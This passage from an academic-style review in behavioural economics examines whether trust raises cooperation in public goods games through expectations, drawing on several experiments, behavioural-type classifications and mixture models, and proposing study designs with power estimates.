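Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by changing people's expectations directly, for example by renaming a game. In an experiment by Dufwenberg and others, calling a public goods game a "community" or a "market" game changed what people expected and how much they contributed. But a name may also change what people think is appropriate.

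Kim, Putterman and Zhang (2022), in *Trust, Beliefs and Cooperation*, gave people information about the other members of their group. They ran six sessions of 20 students each at Brown University. Every student first played a trust game as both sender and receiver. Senders had 50 tokens, the experimenters tripled whatever they sent, and receivers decided how much to return for every amount they might get. Nobody learned any results at this stage.

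The researchers then ranked the 20 students in each session by how much they had sent and by what share they had returned, breaking ties at random. Next, the students played a one-shot public goods game in groups of five. Each had 20 tokens, and every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Each student made a separate decision for five possible groups:

- a group formed at random
- two groups in which the other members had sent relatively much or relatively little, with an average rank above 12 or below 8
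- two groups in which the other members had returned relatively much or relatively little, by the same cut-offs

The instructions never used the words "trust" or "trustworthy". Only one of the five groups, drawn at random, counted for payment. After making all their contributions, students guessed the others' average contribution in each group and could earn five extra tokens for a guess within one token of the actual average. The expectations in the table follow from regressions that Kim and colleagues report.

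| Other members of the group | Average expected contribution | Average own contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Had sent more | about 12.5 | 11.48 |
| Had returned more | about 12.6 | 11.22 |
| Random | about 8.3 | 8.60 |
| Had sent less | about 4.4 | 4.90 |
| Had returned less | about 4.4 | 4.60 |

Students contributed more than twice as much when they thought they were with trusting or trustworthy people. They treated the two kinds of information as interchangeable, although returning money is better evidence of a person's willingness to repay others than sending it, which can be a purely selfish bet.

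Dividing the difference in contributions by the difference in expectations gives an estimate of the causal effect. Between the high and low groups, expectations differed by about 8.2 tokens and contributions by 6.6, so each extra token that students expected from others raised their own contribution by about 0.8. This assumes that the information affected contributions only by changing expectations. When Kim and colleagues compared different students facing the same kind of group, the slope was between about 0.9 and 1.2. This slope is a little higher, as expected, because projection and justification can strengthen the link when different people are compared. The two estimates are still close enough to suggest that most of the link between state expectations and cooperation is causal.

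The experiment also tested guilt as an alternative motive: people might contribute because they think others expect it and don't want to disappoint them. Students guessed what the others expected, but these guesses had no further effect on contributions once the researchers controlled for what students themselves expected.

Kim and colleagues also found signs of projection. Students who had returned more in the trust game expected higher contributions from the same kind of group. Someone who returned half of what they received expected about 1.8 tokens more than someone who returned nothing, if both had sent the same amount. More trustworthy students tended to overestimate what others would give, and less trustworthy students tended to underestimate it. But information moved expectations by about eight tokens, so projection had a modest influence when people had better information to rely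 on.

### What moving expectations leaves open

Every student decided about all five groups in a row. The contrast between the groups may have led some students to exaggerate the differences or guess what the researchers were looking for. Assigning each student to one kind of group would remove this problem. Students stated their expectations after contributing, so some may have been justifying what they gave, but this cannot explain why they contributed more to some groups than to others.

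A harder problem is that information about people can affect cooperation without changing expectations. A student may want to reward those who were generous earlier, or resent giving money to those who were not, and the estimate of 0.8 would then be too high. Pletzer and colleagues' proposal to use information about a partner's past behaviour as an instrumental variable has the same problem. An instrumental variable must change expectations at random and affect cooperation in no other way. Information about past behaviour clearly changes expectations, but it may also change how much people want to help.

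The larger gap is that these experiments don't show that trusting people cooperate because they are trusting. The Brown experiment varied other people's trust, while the students' own disposition stayed the same from group to group. Boone and colleagues' signals of trust likewise changed what people thought about a partner. Both experiments are good evidence that state expectations raise cooperation.

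For trust to cause cooperation through expectations, a trusting disposition would also have to raise those expectations. The evidence for this is only correlational, and it is mixed. Trust was associated with higher expectations in the German trust game but not in Thöni and colleagues' Danish experiment.

### Testing the trait itself

One useful experiment would measure people's general trust and social value orientation several weeks before a one-shot public goods game. Researchers would then randomly assign participants to play with either no information about the other group members or a record of what those members had contributed before. If trust works by filling in for missing information, it should predict contributions much more strongly among people without the record. If trust scores mainly reflect generosity, they should predict contributions about equally well in both conditions.

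If the correlation between trust and cooperation were .15 without information and .05 with it, a study would need about 1,500 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even a clear result would show only how trust and cooperation are related, not whether trust causes cooperation, because the researchers would not have changed anybody's trust.

To show that dispositional trust causes cooperation, researchers would have to change how trusting people are. They could randomly assign some people to spend several weeks doing tasks with reliable strangers, while others did the same tasks alone. A few months later, a different team would measure everyone's general trust and have them play a one-shot game with new partners unconnected to the programme. They would also need to check that the programme had not made people more generous, since that would raise cooperation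 independently of trust. A single dose of oxytocin would be a poor substitute, because its effect on trust is uncertain and probably temporary.

If a programme raised general trust by 0.3 standard deviations and the whole correlation of .15 between trust and cooperation was causal, cooperation would rise by only 0.045 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, or about 2,800 if the programme raised trust by half a standard deviation. With a few hundred participants, researchers would probably fail to detect the effect even if trust did cause cooperation.

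## Whether trust explains differences that behavioural types leave over

Two people of the same behavioural type can contribute very different amounts to the same public good. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* suggests dispositional trust as a possible reason. If so, trust must predict differences in contributions that type does not. This is hard to check, partly because the most common way of classifying people by type removes the uncertainty about others that makes trust matter.

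### Sorting people by their contribution schedules

Most researchers sort people into types with the strategy method, which Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr adapted to public goods games in 2001. Each member of a four-person group decides how many of 20 tokens to contribute, and also fills in a schedule, a table of how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three.

Either decision can count for real money. After everyone has finished, a random draw picks one member of each group. This person's contribution comes from their schedule, and the other three make their ordinary contributions. In an example that Kocher and colleagues gave their participants, the other three contribute 0, 2 and 5 tokens, an average of 2.33, which rounds to 2. If the chosen member wrote down 1 token for an average of 2, the pot holds 8 tokens and everybody gets 3.2 back. Nobody knows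 in advance whom the draw will pick, so everyone has a reason to fill in the schedule honestly.

Researchers then sort the schedules by shape. A free rider writes zero in every row. A conditional cooperator's contributions rise with the others' average contribution, either without ever falling or with a statistically reliable upward trend. A hump-shaped contributor gives more as that average rises up to a point, and less after it. Everyone else goes into a leftover group.

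The table compares the shares in three experiments with those in a 2018 meta-analysis by Thöni and Volk. The meta-analysis figures come from a summary in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026). The Swiss figures come from *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009).

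| Study | Sample | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thöni and Volk | 7,107 schedules | 61% | 19% | 10% | 9% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 Swiss students | 55% | 23% | 12% | 10% |
| Kocher and colleagues | 132 German students | 58% | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| Thöni and colleagues | 1,488 Danish adults | 69% | 15% | about 5% | about 11% |

The shares are fairly similar, although the exact figures depend on how researchers define the types. The Danish schedules had 11 rows instead of 21, so Thöni and colleagues accepted weaker evidence of an upward trend. Under the usual rule, 67% of their participants would have been classified as conditional cooperators, rather than 69%.

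People of the same type also vary a lot. Nearly half of the Danish conditional cooperators matched the others' average exactly, and the rest followed it more loosely. Among the Swiss students, the average schedule was 0.96 tokens plus 0.43 tokens for each token the others gave, so the average student would give about 5 tokens if the others gave 10.

### Clustering and mixture models

With clustering, researchers do not have to define the types in advance. An algorithm groups people with similar contribution patterns, and researchers then name the groups. In a 2019 study by Fallucchi and others, which Hausladen and colleagues summarise, clustering split the conditional cooperators in two. Strong conditional cooperators (38.8%) matched others' contributions roughly one for one, while weak ones (18.9%) responded less. Another 25.8% behaved as if they wanted to earn as much as possible. The remaining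 16.5% fitted none of these groups.

Mixture models start from a list of rules, such as always contributing or never contributing. Researchers estimate what share of people follow each rule, and how often people's choices match their own rule. Call this second number β. If *m* of a person's *n* choices match a rule, the probability of those choices under that rule is:

β^*m* × (1 − β)^(*n* − *m*)

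Multiplying this by the share of people who follow the rule, and adding the results for all the rules, gives the overall probability of the person's choices. The estimates are the shares and the β that make everyone's choices most probable.

Suppose that β is .87, that 44% of people are conditional cooperators and that 32% always contribute. Someone makes ten choices, of which eight match the conditional rule and seven match the rule of always contributing. The extra match makes the conditional rule 6.7 times as likely as the other (.87 / .13), and the larger share of conditional cooperators raises this to 9.2. A single choice can therefore strongly affect which type a person seems to be.

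Mixture models count behaviour that their list of rules doesn't capture as random error. According to Hausladen and colleagues, a 2007 mixture model by Bardsley and Moffatt classified 25% of people as free riders and 6% as altruists. The estimated rate of random errors started at 18.5% and fell as people gained experience.

The share of each type also changes with the game. In a 2021 study by Fallucchi and others, 58% of people reciprocated when they stayed in the same group, but 25% did when the groups kept changing. The share of strategic players, who contribute only when it benefits them, was 9% in fixed groups and 52% in changing ones. Types therefore partly describe how people respond to a situation, not only their dispositions.

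### Estimating what people want

Sorting people into behavioural types is harder in repeated games because they react to what their group does. Earlier studies placed between 16% and 32% of behaviour in a leftover category. Hausladen and colleagues tried to interpret this category using 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games of 7 to 30 rounds.

The researchers first clustered people by the shape of their contributions over time, so someone whose contributions collapsed in round 3 could be grouped with someone whose contributions collapsed in round 8. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what people in each cluster seemed to want, instead of assuming it. This technique treats players as learners who find out which contributions are rewarding, and works backwards from their choices to the rewards that would make those choices sensible. These rewards can reflect fairness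 or reciprocity as well as money. A player can also switch between different sets of rewards, which the researchers call intentions. Going from one intention to two improved the fit the most, and the two were a cooperative one and a defecting one.

The method recovered familiar types, such as persistent free riders and steady cooperators. It also identified a group that Hausladen and colleagues call Switchers, who changed intention in 39% to 48% of rounds and made up 21.4% of the whole sample. Switchers responded only weakly to what others contributed (a correlation of .14, compared with .41 for the other types), so changing expectations do not obviously explain their behaviour.

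Switchers made up 41% of players in seven-round games, 34% in ten-round games, 10% in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. People may settle on a strategy over time, but different people played the games of different lengths, so the decline could also reflect differences between the experiments.

The six clusters in the ten-round games accounted for 29.5% of the variation in contribution patterns. The other 70.5% was variation between people in the same cluster, and 27% of participants were closer to another cluster than to their own. Much of this variation could be due to chance or to the group a person was placed in, since the patterns included what the other members gave. A trait such as trust could still explain a substantial part of it, but a model that uses only contributions cannot show whether it does.

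### Following the same rule with different expectations

When people fill in a contribution schedule, they state how much they would give if the others gave, for example, an average of 12 tokens, so they do not have to guess what the others will give. If trust affects cooperation only through expectations, trusting and distrustful people with the same values should therefore fill in the same schedule. Trust should matter when people have to contribute without knowing what the others will do.

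Suppose two conditional cooperators both give 80% of what they expect the others to give. One expects 12 tokens and gives 9.6, and the other expects 5 and gives 4. Their schedules are identical, so researchers would assign them to the same type, yet their contributions differ by 5.6 tokens. Trust could explain this gap if it explains why their expectations differ.

Now suppose that both expect 12 tokens, but one gives 80% of that and the other 40%, so they contribute 9.6 and 4.8 tokens. The gap is almost as large, but differences in expectations don't cause it. Trust could explain it only if trusting people also follow a more generous rule.

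Fischbacher and Gächter measured both rules and expectations. Their students filled in schedules and played ten rounds with changing partners, stating in each round what they expected the others to give. Filling in the schedule before or after the ten rounds made no detectable difference to the schedules. The researchers predicted each contribution by looking up the student's expectation in that student's own schedule. A student who expected 12 tokens and had written 9 next to 12 was predicted to contribute 9.

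If schedules fully described behaviour, the prediction from a student's schedule would have a weight of 1 in a regression and the student's stated expectation would have a weight of 0. The actual weights were .24 and .67, or .44 and .55 after leaving out the students whose schedules fitted no type. Students therefore contributed an amount between what their schedule implied and what they expected from others. The prediction and the expectation together explained only 34% to 38% of the variation in contributions.

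Expectations affected contributions beyond what the schedules implied, so trust could also matter by raising expectations, but probably not for long. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that a student's new expectation was about .57 times their previous one plus .42 times what the others had just contributed. If trust raised a person's first expectation by 3 tokens and the others' contributions were unaffected, the difference would shrink to 1.7 tokens in round 2, 1 token in round 3 and about 0.1 by round 7. The weight of expectations in contributions also fell from .58 in the first five rounds to .38 in the last five. Trust should therefore matter most in one-shot games and opening rounds.

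### Types in the position uncertainty experiment

In *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game*, Chowdhury Mohammad Sakib Anwar and Konstantinos Georgalos had 96 people, mostly students, play ten rounds in groups of four, with new groups in every round. Each player had 10 tokens, worth 50p each, and contributed either all of them or none. The experimenters tripled the contributions and divided them equally among the group. Players decided one after another, stating in advance what they would do for each total that the players just before them might have contributed.

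The experiment tested a theory by Gallice and Monzón, who argue that even selfish people will contribute if they don't know their place in the order, because a contribution may persuade later players to contribute too. In two of the three treatments, players did not know their position unless they could work it out from how many earlier players they could observe. In the third, they always knew it. The mixture model included four types:

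- Free riders never contribute.
- Altruists always contribute.
- Conditional cooperators contribute if they go first or if at least one player they observe has contributed.
- Players who follow the theory contribute if they see no defection. When they observe only one earlier player, they also forgive a defection about half the time. When they know their position, the theory predicts that they never contribute, so nobody can tell them apart from free riders.

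| | Position unknown, sees two players | Position unknown, sees one player | Position known, sees two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Conditional cooperators | 44.2% | 24.2% | 66.9% |
| Altruists | 31.9% | 40.6% | 7.2% |
| Follow the theory | 17.6% | 25.8% | 25.8%, including free riders |
| Free riders | 6.3% | 9.4% | – |
| Choices that match the type | 87% | 89% | 82% |
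| Choices to contribute | 68% | 72% | 58% |

Matching 82% to 89% of choices is good, but random choices would match half, and always contributing would match 58% to 72%, since people contributed that often. The estimated share of each type is also imprecise because each treatment had only 32 people. For example, the share of conditional cooperators in the first treatment could plausibly be from 24% to 64%.

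Even so, the share of altruists fell from 41% to 7% between the second and third treatments, a larger drop than chance would normally produce. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that some of the apparent altruists contributed to encourage later players to do the same. Contributing costs 10 tokens and returns 7.5, a net loss of 2.5, while each extra contribution from a later player earns the first player 7.5. A selfish player should therefore contribute if doing so raises the expected number of later contributions by more than a third of a contribution.

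Someone who trusts later players to follow a good example might contribute in almost every situation when they don't know their own position, and so look like an altruist. With scores for trust and social value orientation, the researchers could have checked whether the apparent altruists were generous, optimistic about other people or both.

Optimism about later players cannot explain all contributions, though. When people knew that they were last and that both players before them had contributed, they contributed 60% of the time. They could no longer influence anyone, and they would have earned 2.5 more by keeping their tokens.

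### What the paper proposes about trust

Anwar and Georgalos write that other models might produce similar patterns of choices "or explain the remaining heterogeneity", and name dispositional trust as a "potential candidate model". Trust might replace the types, if people who look like different types actually differ in what they expect from others, or it might add to the types by explaining why people of the same type behave differently. The study measured neither trust nor expectations, so its data cannot support either possibility. Anwar and Georgalos say that testing a model of trust would require a questionnaire, a trust game or questions about what people expect.

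They also estimated a version of the model in which each person could have their own error rate, and found almost no differences between people. If everyone departs from their rule about equally often, trust cannot explain why some depart from it more than others. Trust might still affect the direction of the errors. For example, a trusting free rider might sometimes contribute, and a distrustful altruist might defect equally often.

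The paper cites a model that includes trust, from Guzmán, Harrison and colleagues (2019), *A game-theoretic model of reciprocity and trust that incorporates personality traits*. In this model, each player has their own preferences for returning kindness and punishing hostility. Trust is modelled separately, as a bias that makes a person overestimate or underestimate how trustworthy others are.

In the earlier example of a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a first player who cares only about money should cooperate if the partner is more than 50% likely to return cooperation. If the true chance is 55%, a player whose trust adds ten percentage points to their estimate will cooperate, while one whose distrust subtracts ten will defect, even though the two have the same values.

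To test the model, Guzmán and colleagues gave people a questionnaire on trust and reciprocity, then had them play sequential prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners and payoffs. They report that the results confirmed the model's hypotheses, which makes it more plausible that a trust score can represent a bias in expectations. But their players differ by degree rather than belonging to types, so the study does not show whether trust would improve predictions once researchers know a person's type.

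### Evidence from Munich and Denmark

Two experiments measured some form of trust, expectations and contribution schedules in the same people. Kocher and colleagues had students in Munich play a public goods game and then a trust game, and analysed data from 132 of the students. On average, conditional cooperators sent 9.06 of their 20 tokens in the trust game and free riders sent 2.58. Conditional cooperators also expected others to contribute more in the public goods game (7.88 tokens, compared with 4.31 for free riders).

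Each extra token a student sent in the trust game was associated with .35 more tokens contributed to the public goods game. After the researchers controlled for expected contributions, this fell to .09 and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error runs from about −.05 to .22, so a good part of the original association could still be independent of expectations.

The amount sent in the trust game also distinguished free riders from conditional cooperators when the analysis controlled for expectations. For a student who sent five more tokens, the odds of being a free rider instead of a conditional cooperator were about 64% lower. Expectations about others cannot directly affect a contribution schedule, so the amount sent must also reflect something else. This is most likely generosity, since someone who won't share in one game probably won't share in another. When Kocher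 and colleagues added a measure of how much students returned in the trust game, it accounted for part of the effect of the amount sent.

Thöni and colleagues used the standard trust question in Denmark. Participants had 50 kroner each, and the experimenters doubled their contributions and divided the total equally among four people. Conditional cooperators who said that most people can be trusted wrote down larger contributions in their schedules, by 2.7 to 3.6 kroner on average. The fairness question did not predict the schedules. The researchers conclude that the trust question measures preferences for cooperating and the fairness question measures expectations. In their 2012 article, they are more cautious about the fairness question, writing that it "seems to operate through beliefs".

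The link between the trust question and the schedules is reasonably well supported but small. Trust, fairness, age and gender together explained about 2% of the variation in the conditional cooperators' average schedules. The comparison also depends on only about 150 people, the 10% of participants who did not give the trusting answer. Participants who gave the trusting answer were more likely to be conditional cooperators in one version of the analysis but not in another.

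The claim that the trust question does not measure expectations is weaker. It comes from regressions that include both the trust and fairness questions, so they show only what the trust answer adds once the fairness answer is known. The two answers correlate at .33, so including the fairness question may hide part of the link between trust and expectations. When Thöni and colleagues left out the fairness question, trusting people expected the others to give 2.2 kroner more than less trusting people did, a statistically significant difference.

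Their regressions without the fairness question can be compared directly with the Munich results. The total association between trust and contributions is the sum of the part that goes with higher expectations and the part that remains after controlling for them.

| | Munich students | Danish adults |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of trust | Tokens sent in a trust game | Answer to the trust question |
| Total association with contributions | 0.35 tokens per token sent | 4.1 kroner for a trusting answer |
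| Part that goes with higher expectations | 0.26 tokens (75%) | 2.0 kroner (48%) |
| Part that remains | 0.09 tokens (25%) | 2.1 kroner (52%) |

So expectations statistically account for about half of the Danish association, which counts against the view that the trust question measures only preferences. But that share is uncertain. When the researchers also controlled for education, income, attitudes to risk and reasoning style, trusting people expected only 0.2 kroner more, and expectations accounted for almost none of the association. This analysis covered only 904 people, and its margin of error for the difference in expectations was about 3 kroner either way. In both experiments, the share attributed to expectations may also overstate their influence, since people who contribute more may assume that others are like them.

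Expectations were closely related to contributions in Denmark. Together with trust, fairness, age and gender, they explained 59% of the variation in contributions. But trust was not closely related to expectations, and trust, fairness, age and gender together explained less than 3% of the variation in them. Most of the difference between a conditional cooperator who expects others to contribute 12 tokens and one who expects 5 must therefore come from something these questions do not measure.

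### A test on new people

A proper test would include trust in each part of a mixture model where it could matter. As in the experiments proposed earlier, researchers would measure trust and social value orientation weeks before the game. Participants would then fill in a contribution schedule and make an ordinary contribution in a one-shot game with strangers. Before contributing, they would predict how much the others would give and earn money for accuracy.

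The model would have three equations, with trust and social value orientation (SVO) as scores for each person:

- log(chance of being type *k* / chance of being a free rider) = *a* + *b* × trust + *c* × SVO, with separate values of *a*, *b* and *c* for each type
- expected contribution = *d* + *e* × trust + *f* × SVO
- log(β / (1 − β)) = *g* + *h* × trust + *j* × SVO

As before, β is the probability that a choice matches the person's type. In a game with contributions from 0 to 20 tokens, researchers would need to define a match, for example as a contribution within two tokens of what the schedule implies. Trust adds nothing if *b*, *e* and *h* are all zero.

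| Where trust improves predictions | What this would suggest |
|---|---|
| Type shares | Trusting people tend to follow different rules |
| Expectations | Trusting people follow the same rules but expect more from others |
| Error rate | Trusting people follow their rules more or less closely |
| None of these | Something else explains the remaining heterogeneity |

Conditional cooperators can be strong or weak, so people of this type respond differently to others' contributions. The model should therefore predict each person's contribution from their own schedule, not from the average schedule for their type. Otherwise trust could seem to explain the remaining differences when it only separates strong conditional cooperators from weak ones.

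Researchers should estimate the model on some participants and use it to predict the choices of others. Adding trust to a model almost always improves its fit to the data used to estimate it, even if trust has no effect, because the extra parameters can fit chance patterns in those data. Those patterns do not help predict the choices of new participants.

We can compare the models by the probability each gave to what a new person actually did. Suppose someone contributed 10 tokens, and the model without trust had given this a probability of 8% and the model with trust 10%. The model with trust then scores higher for this person by log(.10 / .08) = .22. Averaging these differences over all the new people shows whether trust improves predictions in general. Because the scores are logarithms, giving a very low probability to something that happens lowers a model's score sharply.

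Researchers should compare models with and without trust twice, once including each person's stated expectation and once leaving it out. If trust improves predictions only when the stated expectation is left out, this would support the view that trust works through expectations. If trust still improves predictions when the model includes both the schedule and the stated expectation, it is related to behaviour in some other way. Both comparisons are fair only if the model without trust includes social value orientation, since otherwise an effect of generosity could be mistaken for an effect of trust.

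The study would have to be large, because detecting a correlation of .10, as in the Russian study by Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, takes about 780 people. If 20% of distrustful people and 10% of trusting people were free riders, a study would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the schedules sometimes put people in the wrong type. In a country like Denmark, where few people give the distrustful answer, researchers would have to deliberately recruit distrustful people or use a scale with more than two answers.

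Researchers could start with existing data from the Danish experiment, which include trust answers, expectations, schedules and ordinary contributions from 1,488 people but no measure of social value orientation. They could estimate the model on two thirds of the participants and test it on the rest.

Public data from the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Guzmán and colleagues allow a different check. *Data for: A game-theoretic model of reciprocity and trust* (Villena, Harrison and Guzmán, 2019) includes the choices, questionnaire scores, instructions and code. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, the first player has to guess what the partner will do, while the second already knows what the first has done. If the trust score measures expectations, it should help predict the choices of new first players but do little for second players. If it predicts both equally well, it probably measures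 generosity or reciprocity instead.
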